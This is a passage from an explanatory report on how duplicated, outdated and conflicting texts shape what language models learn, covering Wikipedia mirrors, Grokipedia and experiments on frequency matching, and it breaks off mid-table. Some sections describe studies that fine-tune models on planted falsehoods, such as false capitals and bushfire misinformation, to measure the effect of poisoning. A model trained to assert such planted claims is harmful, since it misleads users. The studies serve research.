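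1. Cut each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words.
2. Apply a hash function to every shingle and keep only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity: the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together.
3. Repeat with 112 hash functions and divide the 112 results into 14 groups of eight.
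4. Treat two documents as likely duplicates if they agree on all eight results in at least one group.
5. Keep one document from each cluster of duplicates.

Two documents with similarity s have a 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ chance of agreeing on at least one whole group. This chance is 92% when s is 0.8 but only 5% when s is 0.5, so the program finds most close copies without comparing every document with every other. Some developers then check the likely duplicates more carefully. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes another multilingual corpus, requires an estimated similarity above 0.8, and the Olmo 3 team aimed for the same level.

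Two revisions of a Wikipedia article can have a similarity below 0.8 even when most of their text is the same. Each shingle is five words long, so changing one word in the middle of a text changes five shingles. An article of 1,000 words has 996 shingles. If editors change 40 scattered words, or 4% of the text, they replace 200 of them. The two revisions then share 796 of 1,196 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.67. About 23 scattered changes are enough to bring the similarity below 0.8, as is adding 300 words at the end and changing nothing else.

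Renumbered footnotes alone can make a deduplication program miss a copy. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of Wikipedia's Qing dynasty article in the public part of RefinedWeb. The passage they print differs only in its footnote numbers, which are each one higher in the second copy, presumably because someone had added a footnote earlier in the article. In a passage with a footnote every 25 words, renumbering changes a fifth of the shingles and lowers the similarity to 0.67, unless the program removes numbers first.

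They also found simpler failures to remove duplicates. C4, a corpus built from a single 2019 crawl, was meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once, but it still contained two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in their line breaks. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, included the same text about Adam Sandler ten times.

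Near-copies can also survive deduplication because modern corpora are so large. After exact deduplication, the Olmo 3 team had 12.7 billion documents. They divided these into 32 shards and ran MinHash separately on each, which removed another 2.9 billion. Pages in different shards were never compared, so an article with hundreds of near-copies could remain in the corpus up to 32 times. A final pass to remove repeated passages also ran on separate shards.

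Even when fuzzy deduplication finds near-identical copies, developers have to choose which one to keep. The commonly used software picks one at random, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks documents by source and quality before removing duplicates, so its developers could prefer an official Wikipedia snapshot to a mirror. Neither method, as described, favours the newer revision.

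After removing duplicates, some developers restore the copies' influence by upsampling each surviving document according to how many duplicates it had. FineWeb2 calls this rehydration. The Portuguese corpus includes similar weights, with a cap for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. FineWeb2 found that rehydration improved its models, perhaps because people tend to copy pages worth copying. But an outdated article can also keep the weight of its mirrors after they have been removed.

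Near-copies that deduplication misses add to memorisation almost as much as exact copies do. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) summarises research that found a near-copy has 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy.

### Which year's Wikipedia a model has learned

If a corpus contains many revisions of an article, the date of the official snapshot may not indicate which revision the model learned best. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues devised a way to identify that revision without access to the training data. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles on English Wikipedia, downloaded 85 monthly versions of each, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version.

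Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. For a text of n tokens, this is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is usually lower on text that was in the model's training data, and lower still on text that appeared there often. If a model's perplexity on the Liverpool article is lowest for the March 2020 version, its training data probably contained a lot of text close to that version.

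Cheng and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each article. For each month, they threw out the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. They called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, which contains three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot, this method correctly gave March 2020.

Newer models best predicted versions of Wikipedia that were years older than expected. RedPajama's developers included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023 in the training data, but their model best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. FalconRW, a model trained only on RefinedWeb, best predicted the version from around January 2020, and must have learned that text from domains other than wikipedia.org.

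The researchers then searched almost 4 trillion tokens of training data to see whether old copies could explain this. They counted a document as a copy if it differed from some monthly version by less than 20%, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest around the dates of the most common versions.

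A comparison of Pythia models trained on the full Pile with those trained on a deduplicated version supports the same conclusion. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 snapshot but left many older copies from the web, so the models' effective cutoff for Wikipedia became earlier and less distinct.

Models of different sizes trained on the same data gave the same date, and so did samples of as few as 100 articles. The low point is often broad, though, so "mid-2019" is better read as the middle of a range. The method covers only the most edited articles, whose wording changes most. It measures which version's wording a model predicts best, but the model may state facts from a different version in its answers.

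Two years later, the pattern was still there. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, ran the same test on five newer models and set the results beside the original ones. This is a selection:

| Model | Training data ends | Best-matching Wikipedia text | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
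| FalconRW 7B | early 2023 | January 2020 | about 36 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 |

These models had read more recent text. Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave them openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether they were more likely to continue in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). On average, the year at which a model switched from past to present was within about ten months of the end of its training data. Llama 3.1 8B switched at 2022, yet it best predicted Wikipedia text from May 2019. Old copies of Wikipedia are a likely reason, but Meta has not released Llama 3's training data, so outsiders can't count the copies as Cheng and colleagues did for RedPajama.

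Outdated training text seems to go with outdated answers. The same researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and an answer that was once correct for 81%. Mirrors can't fully explain this, since the web has had longer to accumulate pages about the 2018 Games than about the 2022 ones.

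Readers should treat the stated cutoff dates of commercial models with similar care. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' dates with the models' own answers and the benchmark's estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the benchmark detected boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. The benchmark didn't test Wikipedia separately, so these dates can't be used to determine which revisions the model learned.

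### When one source counts as six

Old copies would be harmless if a reader could tell that they were copies. Take the earlier example of a claim supported by a source that is right 90% of the time and denied by one that is right 60% of the time, which left the claim 86% likely to be true. Now suppose that n websites carry the weaker source's denial and a reader takes each of them for an independent source. The odds in favour of the claim become

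9 × (2/3)ⁿ.

The probability that the stronger source is right should stay at 86% however many times the weaker source's text appears. Counting each appearance as separate evidence lowers the estimate to 73% with three appearances and to 44% with six, so the weaker source's claim looks more likely. With ten, the number of times the Adam Sandler text occurs in RedPajama, the estimate falls below 14%.

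Copies of the better source also cause a problem, because they make the reader far too confident in the right conclusion. If that source's claim appears twice and the reader counts both, it looks 98.8% likely to be true even before the reader considers the weaker source, when the correct figure is 90%.

In a web corpus, the less reliable source may well be an earlier version of the more reliable one. A 2023 Wikipedia snapshot contains the corrected article on the Warsaw concentration camp once, while any mirror that copied the article before 2019 and never updated it still has the false claim that the camp had gas chambers. Experiments are needed to test whether additional copies of a claim give it more weight in training, and whether repeating a claim within a prompt influences the model.

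Researchers who merge conflicting databases have developed a formal remedy called truth discovery with copy detection. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava describe it in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). The method relies on shared mistakes being much better evidence of copying than shared truths.

Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time about the year a bridge opened, and there are ten equally plausible wrong years. If the sources work independently, they will both give the same wrong year only 1.6% of the time (10 × 0.04²). If one copies the other, they will share a wrong year whenever the original is wrong, which is 40% of the time. A shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 25, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.7 (0.6/0.36), because independent sources are often both right anyway.

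The method estimates how accurate each source is, which sources copy from which, and which claims are true. Each estimate depends on the others, so the method repeats all three until they stop changing much. A claim from a probable copier counts as only a fraction of a vote, so the six copies in the example above would again count as roughly one source.

Deduplication is a cruder way to do the same thing. It compares wording, so it misses a website that paraphrases Wikipedia, whereas copy detection would catch the site by the mistakes it shares with Wikipedia. But copy detection requires each source's answer to each question, preferably in a table. Pretraining text is mostly prose, and extracting billions of claims from it would introduce new errors.

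### Grokipedia as an altered copy

A fork is harder to deal with than a mirror, because some of its text is Wikipedia's and some is new. Russia has a state-sanctioned alternative to Russian Wikipedia called Ruwiki. The best-documented English case is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles.

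For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded almost all of Grokipedia within days of its launch and compared it with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles, but their Wikipedia counterparts received about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that month.

A notice on 56% of the articles stated that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. To measure how similar the articles were to Wikipedia's, the researchers split each article into chunks, used a model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others. Two texts on the same subject will score fairly high even if neither was copied from the other, so 0.77 does not mean that xAI copied 77% of the text.

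Some articles without the notice still copy text from Wikipedia word for word. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India, for example, repeated Wikipedia's opening, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Copy detection uses shared mistakes like this one. PolitiFact's *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) also found articles copied almost entirely from Wikipedia.

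*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most edited on English Wikipedia. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, one in which the Grokipedia article stayed close to the original and one in which Grok had largely rewritten it. The two encyclopedias differed most on subjects including politics, history and religion.

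Deduplication would probably catch many articles in the first group, at least those with nearly identical wording. It would miss the rewritten ones, even where Grok took the facts from Wikipedia, so a model trained on both would get the same facts from what look like two independent encyclopedias.

### Grokipedia's sources and political slant

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but its articles are much longer. In the sample that Yasseri and Mohammadi studied, it had 21 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35.

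Its choice of sources is also worse by Wikipedia's standards. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations against the ratings that Wikipedia's editors maintain:

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sources rated generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Sources rated generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for a collection of this size, but a human editor would probably have removed the citations.

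This comparison used the opinions of Wikipedia's editors to judge a rival, Grokipedia, and Musk says those editors are biased. The researchers therefore repeated it with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 accounted for 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap than before. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this study independently.

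Yasseri and Mohammadi found that the rewritten articles cited more right-leaning news outlets than their Wikipedia counterparts, while the close copies differed little. The rewritten articles still cited mostly left-leaning outlets. This study scored whole outlets, not the text of the articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs, describes an earlier study of the text itself. That study found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

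The most detailed study suggests that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia much more consistently in its biographies of Republicans than in those of Democrats. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of American politicians. It used a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that they support liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was to the right of Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of 590 Democrats.

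Koch and Posztos compared articles with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. The more conservative the politician, the further right the article leaned, and this steady trend was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia moved articles on the most liberal politicians to the left and those on the most conservative to the right, which suggests that it was not favouring Republicans. Grok perhaps tends to describe politicians as their supporters would. Articles on Republicans showed no clear extra shift in races where Musk's political group had spent heavily.

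One of their examples is Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing in neutral terms, while Grokipedia's sentence about it introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The description may well be accurate. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position. None of these studies of slant measures how many of Grokipedia's statements are false.

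### The case for Grokipedia, and its frozen summer

None of these studies supports Musk's promise that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), published by Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, makes a more modest case for the project but harshly criticizes the writing.

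Grokipedia has two articles on Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One merges him with a baseball player of the same name. The other runs to 5,600 words, explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and contains 32 errors by Adair's count, only seven of which were pure inventions. Wikipedia's article on him is 700 words long and has no errors.

But Adair also finds faults in the Wikipedia article. It dwells on trivial events, plays down larger ones and contains no criticism of Adair's work. Grok is good at finding details on obscure web pages, and Adair thinks it can add context and balance that Wikipedia's overworked editors miss. Adair concludes that those editors should learn from it. This is a tiny sample, since it covers only one person's biography, though few people are better placed than Adair to check it.

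DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, also think that many of the articles are thorough and well structured, but they are concerned about how xAI maintains them. Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly. They submit suggestions for Grok to accept or reject, which at first it typically did within a few minutes. The site grew to more than 6 million articles, and in mid-March 2026 Grok seems to have rewritten much of it. Around 24 April, Grok stopped accepting or rejecting suggestions.

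DiResta and Robertson examined more than 34,000 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months. About 13,000 suggestions were awaiting a decision. They also compared archived copies of some 480 pages from before and after the halt to check whether Grok was still changing articles out of public view, and found that none had changed. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on 12 June, but weeks later its Grokipedia article still didn't mention the listing.

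Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September, according to Adair, after a halt of about five months. During the halt, the site was in effect a snapshot, though it looked like a live encyclopedia.

The 2025 comparisons describe a version of Grokipedia that the rewrite has largely replaced, and the new version was much less wordy in the July audit. The slant has been more stable. When Koch and Posztos repeated their test in November 2026, the average shift for the same politicians was almost the same as in February.

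### Citation in live search and presence in training data

AI assistants sometimes cite Grokipedia. According to DiResta and Robertson, a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells web-traffic data, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, roughly 70 times as many.

These citations come from live search, in which the assistant finds web pages while answering a question, puts what it finds into the prompt and links to it. Users can follow the link to see where a claim came from. If xAI corrects the article, or the search engine stops returning it, the problem goes away. During the freeze, an assistant that relied on Grokipedia's SpaceX page could have missed the share listing even if it had searched the web that day.

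A citation to a page is not evidence that the model trained on it, because a model can cite pages that didn't exist when its training ended. It can also train on pages it never cites. In a Lawfare discussion, DiResta raised the question of whether such text is entering training data or search data. It plausibly is entering training data, since Grokipedia is a large public website, but the companies behind the leading models don't publish lists of the sites they train on. The Olmo 3 team does document its sources, but it published its paper within weeks of Grokipedia's launch, too early to show whether Grokipedia's text is entering training data.

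In principle, researchers could adapt the perplexity test to check whether a model predicts Grokipedia's wording better than Wikipedia's. But language models usually predict machine-written text better than human-written text, whether or not it was in their training data, so a fairer test would compare Grokipedia's articles with unpublished ones that Grok had newly written on the same subjects.

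## What a model learns when its training texts contradict each other

A corpus that includes several years of Wikipedia, an altered copy of it and much of the public web will contain more than one version of many facts. In the simplest case, nothing in the text shows where a version came from. For example, some documents give 1931 as the year a bridge opened and others give 1934, but the wording before the date is the same in all of them.

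### Matching the frequencies

Suppose 70% of these documents give 1931 and 30% give 1934. If the model assigns probability p to 1931 and the rest to 1934, its average loss on the date is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that put 99% on 1931 would have a lower loss on most of the documents but a much higher loss on the others, and its average loss would be 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards frequency matching, in which a claim found in 70% of the texts gets about 70% of the probability.

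When ten documents split seven to three in favor of 1931, the loss leads the model to give 1931 a probability of 70%, whether the documents are independent or copied. This is not calibrated trust, because the chance that 1931 is correct depends on which is true. Suppose only those two years are possible and each original document is right 60% of the time. If all ten documents are independent, 1931 is about 84% likely to be correct. If the seven are copies of one document and the three are copies of another, it is 50% likely.

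Small models divide their probability between answers when their training texts conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) invented 1,000 people and gave each two Wikipedia-style biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the person's university. They then trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters further on these biographies. The models were less certain of the answer than copies trained on only one biography per person, because part of the probability went to competing answers. This result is consistent with frequency matching, but it doesn't show that the split was exactly even.

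A model can learn a false sentence without changing much else, because it matches its training texts separately in each context. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country they targeted. When they compared the true and false capitals as endings to a simple sentence, the models favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time. A fixed program then tried to pick the capital from eight cities, using only the models' answers to questions about whether it was in a given group of four. The program picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of trials, so the models' older knowledge had evidently survived in their answers to other questions.

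The further training that assistants go through can also break the match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes well-calibrated probabilities as a natural result of the pretraining loss, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. Neither paper predicts that calibration will hold reliably after developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others.

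*The One-Word Census* (2026) gave short prompts to 105 models and found that their most popular answer was the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable. This is weaker evidence against frequency matching than it looks, because how often people write "potato" overall differs from how often they write it when asked to name a vegetable.

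### When the model has to give one answer

The answer a user reads also depends on how the software chooses among the model's possible answers. If 1931 has a probability of 70% and the software picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, users get 1931 seven times out of ten. If it always takes the most probable answer, they get 1931 every time. *Transcendence* (2024) compares settings close to this second one to a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data.

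Such a vote can be much more accurate than any of the voters. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time, because about 20 experts agreed on each true fact while the other 80 split among many wrong answers. Answers drawn at random from the model stayed close to the experts' own 20% accuracy.

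The vote fails if the experts share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often do, but found that a model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. This may not hold for fringe subjects, where believers are often the most eager to write.

### Random errors and a consistent false rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the most careful test of how the type of error matters. In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

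Krestnikov's measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for that problem, which is 12 on average for random errors and one for a consistent rule. A model that only matches the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, because half of the solutions in that data were correct.

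| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Share, consistent false rule | Pairwise score, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, the correct solution scored nine points higher at 86 million parameters than its frequency would predict. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it had no advantage at any model size. The scores in that column are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign higher probability to shorter texts. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

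Small models give some probability to wrong answers that were not in their training data, so their low scores against random errors don't mean that they rated false solutions above correct ones. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, where the share should have been 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. On a second corpus, in which problems appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the advantage against random errors was present from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

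### Why pairwise scores overstate the effect

Researchers usually test for a preference by counting how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a single wrong one. The last column of the table shows the results of this test, which suggest a strong preference for truth at every size.

Suppose half the training texts give the correct answer to a question, and the other half give one of ten equally common wrong answers, with no way for the model to predict which. A model that matches these frequencies will put 50% of its probability on the correct answer and 5% on each wrong one. The correct answer will then be ten times as likely as any wrong answer it is compared with, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely.

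Krestnikov showed this directly by training the smallest model on problems with either one false rule or a random choice between two. The pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct answer's share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 37 points above chance, four times the share's nine points. Comparing the correct solution's probability only with that of the wrong solution in the corpus gives 77.6%, which still overstates the margin above chance threefold.

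An earlier version of the paper used the jump as evidence for its main theory, which the title refers to. Training a language model is mathematically close to compressing its corpus. A consistent rule takes little space to store, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so training might favour truth because it compresses better. If so, the more stored numbers a false rule needs, the more probability it should lose to the correct answer. Krestnikov tested rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored numbers, found no such trend, and withdrew the claim.

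In that test, the correct answer beat the rule with one stored number, with a share of 55.6%, and this result remains unexplained. The rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication, is about as consistent as a false rule can be, so consistency alone does not always make a false rule do as well as the correct one.

### Errors that a model can predict

The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov took problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each and changed only the method of choosing among them for the corpus. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the model could learn.

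In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random, five points above the baseline, and 43.4% when the choice was learnable, seven points below. Results were similar for models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The share was about 49% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

The drop below 50% may mean only that the models became less sure of the correct answer and spread the lost probability over all the alternatives, not that they came to favour the false answers. When the correct answer was compared with only the wrong answer that the rule selected, it still held 65% of the probability.

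All of these tests used right and wrong answers equally often. When Krestnikov made a consistent false rule more common than the correct one, models soon favoured it. The smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. The pairwise score is safe to use here because each problem has only one false answer.

Random errors were much less likely to displace the correct answer. When the training texts contained four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still assigned the correct answer 36% of the probability, well above its frequency of 20%. The other 64% was spread over several wrong answers, so the correct one would often have been the most probable.

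Krestnikov also used 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One corpus mixed the originals with copies in which every name, date or number was replaced with a random one of the same type. The other mixed them with copies in which the replacements were consistent, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models favoured the original over the random version in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs, and over the consistent version in 45.9% to 48.7%.

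Only the result for consistent swaps is informative. A typical paragraph had eight swapped items, so random swaps could produce a huge number of false versions, and a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the true version in nearly every comparison. Consistent swaps produce a single false version, and on real prose, as in mathematics, the models did not favor the true version over it.

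### Vandalism and organised accounts

These results suggest that scattered vandalism on Wikipedia affects a model differently from an organised fringe account. Vandalism resembles random error. If one vandal changes the year of the bridge to 1831, another to 2031 and a third to a joke, no version gains much probability. The nationalist history in the captured Croatian edition was more like a consistent rule. It was much the same from article to article, so a model that had learned it from some articles could predict it in others. If the analogy holds, training would discount the vandals' errors to some extent and give the organised account about as much probability as its share of the texts.

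This is an inference from small models and mostly mathematical text, and nobody has tested it on real disputes. Real fringe accounts might do worse than Krestnikov's false rules, because a false death toll contradicts census figures and court records elsewhere in the corpus, whereas a false rule for expanding brackets contradicts little beyond the correct solutions. When Krestnikov added checks that tied the false rule to other results, the correct answer won 71% of pairs in the smallest model, compared with 47% without them, though only on the pairwise measure. Fringe accounts can also do better if their supporters write more.

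Some evidence from real misinformation suggests that a model can retain the gist of a story but lose its details. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading posts and prompted them for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

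Some of those answers repeated the story without the number 183. When the researchers kept the misleading wording about arrests but used the correct figure of 24, models still learned to assert the arrests. The study is small and had no comparison with scattered errors. Its three training runs produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Still, it suggests that checking a model for a false number could miss the false story around it.

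### How many documents a fact needs

Before these experiments, the best-known account of what models learn from repetition was about how often a fact appears in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

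People in a similar test did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that those documents caused the model to recall the answers.

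Later work supports the pattern and adds model size as a factor. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. In the 16 models in their main analysis, the number of parameters and the amount of scholarly work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. But seeing a fact often doesn't guarantee that a model will retain it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it forgot some facts it had just seen more than 1,000 times and learned others it had seen ten times or fewer.

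The number of documents about the bridge affects whether a model can recall anything about it, while the ratio between versions affects which year it gives. Seven documents against three is the same ratio as 70,000 against 30,000, but a model may learn nothing from only ten documents. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned both names, whatever they claimed about them, and in a sample they checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Their curve therefore can't show which version a model will give when documents disagree. On an obscure subject, Wikipedia and its copies may supply most of the documents, so few others would contradict a mistake in them.

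### Truthful and untruthful personas

Real documents differ in style, and a document's style can indicate which version it gives. Suppose two-thirds of the texts about the bridge are encyclopedic and the rest are forum posts, and that 95% of the encyclopedic texts give 1931 but only 20% of the forum posts do. Overall, 1931 still appears in 70% of the texts. But a model that recognises the style will do better by predicting 1931 with 95% probability in an encyclopedic passage and 20% in a forum post.

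In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models also group authors into truthful and untruthful "personas". A model might group the BBC with the *New York Times* because their writing shares features, and then predict that an author in that group will be truthful on a subject it has never seen that author write about.

Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. On unrelated questions of the same kind, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers cut it to 10%. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the others, the model seems to have learned a general habit of answering truthfully. It may also have learned the simpler trick of answering "no", which is often right because many of the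 questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

A second experiment used arithmetic with invented authors and operators, where each operator had a true and a false meaning. If the training data contained a group of authors who were truthful about everything, the model predicted that a new author who was truthful about three operators would also be truthful about a fourth. Without such a group, it predicted false answers for the same author. Every equation included a symbol identifying its author, so the model never had to infer the author from the writing.

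Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, removed the symbol and varied the style instead. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies that appeared equally often. The model favoured details from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts in 64% of comparisons, and details from correctly spelled texts over those from badly spelled ones in 60%. Each side had only one version of a fact, so the problem with pairwise scores doesn't arise. According to Li and colleagues, the preference arises because models seem to favour the features of texts that agree with most other texts. This would help Wikipedia, which is written formally, but also a captured edition or a machine-written fork in the same style.

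A model can also learn to track truth without cues from style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tiny model trained on pairs of claims that were either both true or both false. The model first memorised the facts, and much later developed an internal signal for whether the first claim was true, which lowered its loss on the second claim. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, behaved in a way consistent with this. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones.

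This can arise in ordinary pretraining only if false claims cluster in the same documents. Ravfogel and colleagues found that "certainly false" events appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label means the article reports that the event did not happen, so the finding is weak evidence about articles that are wrong.

In their tiny model, "true" also meant only the answer that appeared most often for a given subject. If most texts repeated a falsehood, the same mechanism would class the correct minority as unreliable. More pretraining does not steadily fix this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models switched back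 and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true.

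## How a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another

How often the rest of the corpus agrees with a source is a more direct clue to its accuracy than its style. Language models aren't told how often this happens, but the evidence is scattered through their training data. Suppose a newspaper and a tabloid contradict each other about 100 events, and other documents match the newspaper on 90 of them. A model that had learned this pattern could favor the newspaper's account of a 101st event that only those two cover. Researchers have tested whether models do this by training them on invented sources whose reliability the researchers control.

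### Two invented news sources

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Each description began with the name of an invented news source, either TechNews or BusinessNews, and the two sources disagreed about what each chatbot did. One might report that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it replies with antonyms.

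For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two reports. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched the TechNews report. The other 20 chatbots had only the two conflicting reports. After training, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots did.

| How often unlabelled text matched TechNews | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
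|---|---|
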